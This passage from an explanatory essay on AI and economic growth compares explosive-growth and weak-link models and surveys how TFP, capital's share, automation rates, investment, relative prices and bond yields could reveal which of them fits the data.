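AI computing has grown the fastest of the inputs discussed here, with the stock of chips doubling every seven months, but this happened while AI was only a small part of the economy. According to Epoch AI's launch post, 10 percent of world output would have been about 50 times the investment in computing in early 2025, which implies that this investment was about 0.2 percent of output. If spending doubled every year, it would pass 10 percent around the end of 2030. Soon after that, it could grow only about as fast as output, so the stock of chips would grow more slowly unless chips became much cheaper or AI had already accelerated the rest of the economy.

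Adoption lags far behind what AI can do. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, AI was involved in only about 10 percent of the work in the tasks it affects. GATE has no such lag, because in the model AI is used for a task as soon as that is technically possible and worth the computing. If AI could do 30 percent of tasks but firms used it for only a tenth of them, unlimited machine labour at GATE's σ would raise effective labour by 8 percent instead of multiplying it by 2.5. Growth could still be close to what GATE predicts if firms caught up in five years, but it would look much more like the past century's if they took as long as they did with electricity.

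## What measurements could separate the models and what they show so far

Economic output data can't soon show which models are right. In the slower simulation by Jones and Tonetti, where machines keep improving as they have since 1950, growth eventually explodes, levels off or fades, depending on how hard the last tasks are to automate. But the three paths are practically identical for about 75 years.

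A break with the past would appear much sooner in output. If machines throughout the economy began to improve like computers, income per person would be about 40 percent above its old trend after ten years. In the slower simulation, it is only 3 percent above trend after twenty years.

The larger a change in TFP growth, the sooner economists could be sure of it. Suppose growth in a single year typically differs from its long-run average by 1.5 percentage points. An average over n years then has a standard error of 1.5/√n points, and a rise stands out clearly once it is twice the standard error. A rise of half a point would take 36 years to stand out, one point would take nine years, and three points would take a single year. Recessions would lengthen the wait, because bad years tend to come together.

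### What each family predicts

Some other measurements could show a difference earlier than output does.

| Measurement | If growth is heading for an explosion | If weak links hold growth back | When the predictions part |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | Usually rises | Stays near 1 percent a year or rises slowly | Within ten years if the rise is a point or more |
| Labour productivity growth | Keeps rising | Rises slowly | About as soon as for TFP |
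| Capital's share of income | Often rises towards 100%, but can stay constant | Stays constant, or falls if some tasks always need people | Late, and not in every version |
| Income paid to computing | Rises as computing gets cheaper | Falls, unless computers take over enough new tasks | After a large fall in price |
| Investment as a share of output | Rises well above today's level | Stays close to today's level | Before growth rises, if investors see it coming |
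| Real interest rates | Rise | Change little | Before growth rises, if investors see it coming |
| Price of human services relative to automated ones | Rises, then falls when machines learn to provide them | Keeps rising | When machines take over a large service |
| Share of tasks that need people | Shrinks faster and faster | Shrinks at about the historical rate, or stops shrinking | Within about five years if automation is fast |

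TFP growth can fail to register an economic acceleration. In the robot economy that Erdil and Besiroglu describe, output can grow more than 30 percent a year even though technology never improves. The growth comes from building more machines, so standard accounting attributes it to capital and records no TFP growth. The acceleration would still show up in output per person.

### Nordhaus's tests

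The Yale economist William Nordhaus turned most of these predictions into tests. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021) is the published version. The figures below come from the working paper (Nordhaus 2015), whose data end between 2012 and 2014. Nordhaus defines a singularity as economic growth above 20 percent a year.

He applies the logic of Baumol's cost disease to information. The cost of computing fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2012, but this can speed up the whole economy only if spending shifts towards information, which requires the σ between information and everything else to be above 1. The shift could happen in what consumers buy or in the inputs firms use, so he tests for both.

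| Sign of an approaching singularity | What American data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending moves to industries with fast productivity growth | It did not | Negative |
| TFP growth rises | 1.3% a year on average from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, ever faster | 1.5% a year in the 1990s, 0.5% from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
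| The capital stock outgrows output | The ratio fell 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Information makes up more of the capital stock | Intellectual property, including software, rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages rise faster | 2.6% a year in the 1990s, 1.5% from 2000 to 2013 | Negative |

Even the two positive tests put the singularity far away. In Nordhaus's model, growth passes 20 percent when capital earns about 80 percent of income. If the trend since 2000 continues, capital will reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital, which consists of information-processing equipment and intellectual property, rose from 4.6 percent of the capital stock in 1960 to 10.1 percent in 2012. At that pace, it would take more than another 130 years to reach 80 percent.

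Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, objected that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. A phone now includes a free map and a torch, and national accounts value free services at zero. Nordhaus answers that businesses bought 77 percent of information technology in 2002. If an airline uses free internet services to fill its planes better, the gain shows up in the airline's productivity even if nobody measured the services correctly. Consumers could still have unmeasured gains, but those gains would have to be enormous to hide an approaching singularity.

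The dates are much weaker evidence than the test results. Nordhaus extends past trends at a constant pace, and the two families of models disagree about whether the pace will stay constant. With σ above 1 and a fixed set of automated tasks, the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows in proportion to how fast machine work grows relative to human work. If machine work began to multiply ten times as fast, a change that would have taken a century would take ten years. Tests on data up to 2014 cannot show what general-purpose AI systems will do, but they do show that half a century of rapid progress in computing had not started an acceleration.

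### Why capital's share can mislead

Newer figures extend the more important of Nordhaus's positive tests. In the official data that Jones and Tonetti use for American private business, capital's share of income was 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in 1975 and 2000, and 42 percent in 2023. From 2000 to 2023, the share rose by an average of 0.4 percentage points a year, slightly slower than the trend Nordhaus found for the whole economy. At that rate, it would reach 80 percent around 2120.

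The increase in capital's share of income is consistent with explosive growth, but it could have other causes. Nordhaus warns that economists don't understand the increase well, and that some suspect housing or measurement errors. In Davidson and colleagues' model, machine labour that does 13 percent of all tasks earns about 8 percent of national income, and the capital share rises by a similar amount on the way to the model's threshold. Capital's share of American income rose 9 percentage points between 2000 and 2023 and growth did not take off, so another increase of that size would not prove that the economy had passed the threshold.

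Growth can also explode while capital's share stays constant, so measuring that share alone could miss the explosion. In the faster simulation by Jones and Tonetti, when the human share of tasks approaches zero without reaching it, capital's share remains at about 37 percent and income still becomes infinite before 2060. Growth accelerates because machines take over the remaining human tasks faster and faster, while the falling price of machine work keeps capital's share from rising.

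The series therefore fits both families of models. A rise to 60 or 70 percent would count against models in which weak links permanently hold growth back, because they have no obvious mechanism for producing it. A steep fall would suggest that automation had stalled while machines kept getting cheaper.

Income paid to computing is more informative, and so far it supports models with weak links, since computers' share of income has fallen since 2000 even though they do more. Nordhaus found a similar pattern in the capital stock. Relative to output, the quantity of computers grew 21 percent a year in the 1990s and 6 percent a year from 2000 to 2012, yet their share of the value of all private capital fell from 0.7 percent in 1990 to 0.5 percent in 2012. This evidence describes computers that people operate. If AI systems start to replace the operators, the income paid to computing should rise,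 probably before anything unusual appears in economy-wide productivity.

### Separating the building of data centres from the use of AI

Nordhaus finds that TFP grew by an average of 1.3 percent a year from 1949 to 2014. Jones and Tonetti find 1.2 percent for the same sector from 1950 to 2023. The years after 2014 therefore did not raise the long-run average, although an average over seven decades would hide a change in the last year or two. These data fit both families of models, because the weak-link model predicts that growth stays near its past rate and the models of explosive growth predict little acceleration until machines do much more of the work.

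A rise in output during an AI boom would be easy to misread, because building data centres adds to GDP even if they are never used. Suppose annual spending on data centres rises by half a percent of GDP, and half of the extra money pays for imported equipment. Imports don't count as domestic output, so only the other half adds to GDP, raising growth that year by a quarter of a percentage point. This contribution to growth disappears when spending stops rising, even if spending stays high.

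Once the data centres operate, they can raise labour productivity without raising TFP. Growth accounting splits the growth of output per hour into two parts:

growth of output per hour = g_TFP + s × growth of capital per hour

where s is capital's share of income. If AI chips earn 1 percent of national income and their number doubles, they add about 0.7 points to labour productivity growth (1 percent of ln 2), and TFP doesn't change. The gain is real, but it lasts only as long as companies keep buying chips at that rate.

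The remaining part comes from using AI well and is the hardest to measure. Firms that reorganise around AI spend staff time on work that produces nothing to sell yet, which makes TFP look too low at first and too high later. TFP also rises in any boom, because busy firms use their existing workers and equipment more fully. Better evidence would come from industries that use AI heavily but build no data centres, such as law, insurance or accounting. If output per hour rose there without a matching rise in equipment, construction spending could not explain the increase.

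Both families of models predict that AI will make its users more productive, so even a clear gain in such industries would not by itself favour explosive growth. The models differ on whether that gain leads to a larger one, and economists couldn't tell from a single rise of one or two points. They would need to see growth rise, and then rise again by at least as much, because of something other than construction.

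### Counting the tasks that still need people

The automation rate, q, should distinguish slow from fast growth sooner than anything else in the national statistics. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81 percent of tasks in 2023. The table starts from that share and shows how it would change at four automation rates.

| Remaining human tasks taken over each year | Automated share after 5 years | After 10 years |
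|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, the historical rate | 83% | 84% |
| 4%, the rate in the computer industry | 85% | 87% |
| 10% | 89% | 93% |
| 20% | 94% | 98% |

Researchers using today's methods could not distinguish the top two rows after five years, because the 81 percent figure comes from a language model's judgements and could be wrong by ten points or more. The bottom row is far enough from the top one that even a crude survey would detect the difference. Asking the same questions about the same tasks every year would help, because a consistent error would affect the measured change much less than the level.

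Economists can also infer the rate from official statistics, as Benjamin Jones and Liu did for manufacturing. If income shares are stable and all the automated tasks are alike, the ratio of machine tasks to human tasks grows 1−σ times as fast as machine work grows relative to human work. If machine work grows 5 percent a year faster than human work and σ is 0.3, the ratio must grow 3.5 percent a year, which implies a q of 2.8 percent when 81 percent of tasks are automated. If σ is 0.6, the same statistics imply a q of only 1.6 percent. How well economists can use national accounts to check the language model's answers therefore depends on how precisely they know σ.

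So far, estimates of the share of tasks that need people weakly support slow growth. They show steady automation up to 2023, but they end just as firms began to use chatbots. Newer measures from AI laboratories, including Anthropic's index, show much faster automation of a few kinds of research, but they don't cover nursing or construction.

### Investment and relative prices

High investment in AI would fit either family of models. If AI raised world output, now about $110 trillion, by 2 percent and then did nothing more, the gain would be worth roughly $2 trillion every year. That would justify a great deal of spending on chips, but *Past Automation and Future AI* would treat the increase as an ordinary one-time gain.

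According to Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue that capital spending by large American technology firms, combined with industry forecasts, implies high expected GDP growth, though with large uncertainty. That inference depends on the accuracy of the forecasts, and companies may also spend heavily because they fear losing customers to a competitor. Investment by other kinds of firms would be stronger evidence, because an economy about to multiply its machines needs factories, power plants and robots as well as data centres. Competition among a few technology companies would not easily explain a rise in investment from a fifth of output to a third.

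Relative prices have so far moved as the weak-link model predicts. While the price of computing halved about every year, the price of all private capital relative to wages fell by only 0.5 to 1.5 percent a year in Nordhaus's data, because most capital is buildings and ordinary equipment. Services that depend on people have been getting more expensive for generations.

However, rising prices for human services don't count against a later growth explosion, because both families of models predict that whatever people still do will become scarce and expensive as machines become plentiful. Their predictions differ when machines learn a service that used to need people. If the price of home repairs or care for the elderly started to fall relative to manufactured goods, without a loss of quality, it would mean that machines had removed a weak link. A fall in the price of software or translation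 would be much weaker evidence, since both families predict it.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Bond prices depend on what investors expect, so they could change long before growth does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save today, and some will want to borrow against their future income. Less saving and more borrowing push the interest rate up.

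Extinction has the same effect, because nobody saves for a future in which everyone is dead. In the simplest model,

real interest rate = ρ + γ g + d

- ρ is impatience, or how much less people care about next year than about this one.
- γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer.
- g is the expected growth of consumption per person.
- d is the chance per year that everybody dies.

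With γ = 2, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by two points. If people were certain that growth would be 30 percent instead of 2 percent, the rate would be 56 points higher.

Investors can't be certain that a growth explosion will happen, which makes the effect on interest rates far smaller. At γ = 2, someone who has become ten times as rich values an extra dollar only a hundredth as much, so a bond that pays out after an explosion is almost worthless to its owner. If the chance of an explosion or extinction before a bond matures is p, the bond's price falls by about the fraction p. For a bond that matures in T years, this raises the interest rate by −ln(1−p)/T.

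| Chance of explosion or extinction before the bond matures | Extra interest on a 30-year bond | Extra interest on a 10-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points | 1.1 points |
| 33% | 1.4 points | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 6.9 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points | 23 points |

If bond buyers were confident that growth would explode within ten years, interest rates would be clearly higher. But believing there is a 10 percent chance of this within thirty years adds only a third of a percentage point, which changes in government borrowing and central bank policy could easily hide. Interest rates are therefore much better for ruling out strong beliefs in explosive growth than for measuring weak ones.

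Earlier studies often found a weak or even negative link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues argue that those studies measured real rates badly because researchers had to guess what inflation people expected. They use bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates on these bonds went with higher GDP growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Surveys of inflation forecasts in 89 countries gave similar results. The bond data go back only to 1985 at the earliest, so they contain very few separate 20-year periods, and none includes growth near 30 percent.

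In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or markets were badly underestimating it. By the arithmetic above, low rates are good evidence that investors did not think an explosion was more likely than not, but they reveal little about whether investors gave it a one-in-ten chance.

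### Objections to the interest-rate test

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. If growth means more of the same goods, a richer person has less use for extra money. But if it brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, money could be worth more to them in the future than today. People would then save for those goods, and interest rates might fall.

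Competition for wealth could also make interest rates a less reliable measure of expected growth. In a model by Maresca (2025), households expect wealth to have strategic value once transformative AI arrives, so they accept lower returns on productive capital to own more of it. Interest rates come under strong upward pressure well before any breakthrough and diverge from the return on capital. High rates would then indicate that people expect powerful AI, but not how much growth they expect from it.

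Share prices would be an even worse guide. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and Chow and colleagues show that either effect can be larger. AI shares may also boom only because investors expect a few companies to take profits from others.

A more basic limitation is that interest rates, like surveys, reflect beliefs about growth. Bond investors have money at stake, which gives them strong reasons to be careful, but they have never experienced explosive growth and may be basing their expectations on the same history of steady growth as everyone else.

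### How bonds react to new AI models

Interest rates have fallen when AI companies released better models, though they should have risen if investors expected AI to raise growth. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds around 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Average yields (the annual return to an investor who holds a bond until it matures) fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too.

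To test whether AI progress caused the decline, they sorted the releases by how forecasts on the site Metaculus changed afterward. The decline was concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, and was smaller and statistically insignificant around the others. The pattern held when they left out any one, two or three events, and when they controlled for other economic news. Yields began to fall before the release dates, which could mean that some people had early access to the models or that something else was moving the market.

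In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an economy with no scarcity) by 0.098 percentage points. Both figures are hard to accept as lasting changes. Thirty releases would have removed about 1.5 points of expected growth, most of the 2 percent by which American income per person normally grows each year. Perhaps the effect fades after the six weeks, or investors who expect higher growth have some other reason to buy government bonds.

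One such reason is the government's finances. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth brings in much more tax but raises spending only a little, which makes government debt safer, so investors accept a lower yield. They calculate that 0.1 points of extra productivity growth would make American government debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower yields by about 0.7 points. In an earlier sample of 17 releases, ten-year yields fell 0.09 points over fifteen days, which by this calculation implies only about 0.01 points of extra growth. The size of the effect on yields is uncertain, because a later passage in the paper gives a fall of 1.01 points for the same extra growth.

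Comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-linked bonds helps a little. If extinction or unlimited abundance would make both worthless, a change in the chance of such an outcome would not change the ratio of their prices. Lustig and colleagues report that the ratio did change, in a way that suggests lower expected inflation, so a smaller chance of an extreme outcome can't be the whole explanation.

Andrews and Farboodi also discuss who gains from AI. If the profits go mainly to shareholders, the more cautious households who buy government bonds may expect to become poorer even as the economy grows faster. The gains may also go to wealthy people who save most of their income, which would raise demand for safe bonds. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) offers some support for these explanations. It finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of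 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open models presumably spread the gains more widely. Better public finances alone would not easily explain the difference, since growth from open models also brings in tax revenue.

None of these readings implies that investors expect explosive growth. They differ on whether AI news slightly raises or slightly lowers expected growth, so the reactions are too ambiguous to support either family of models. Bonds from governments with little debt would help test the explanation based on public finances, because faster growth does much less to make those bonds safer. If their yields fell just as much around AI releases, that explanation would be much less plausible.
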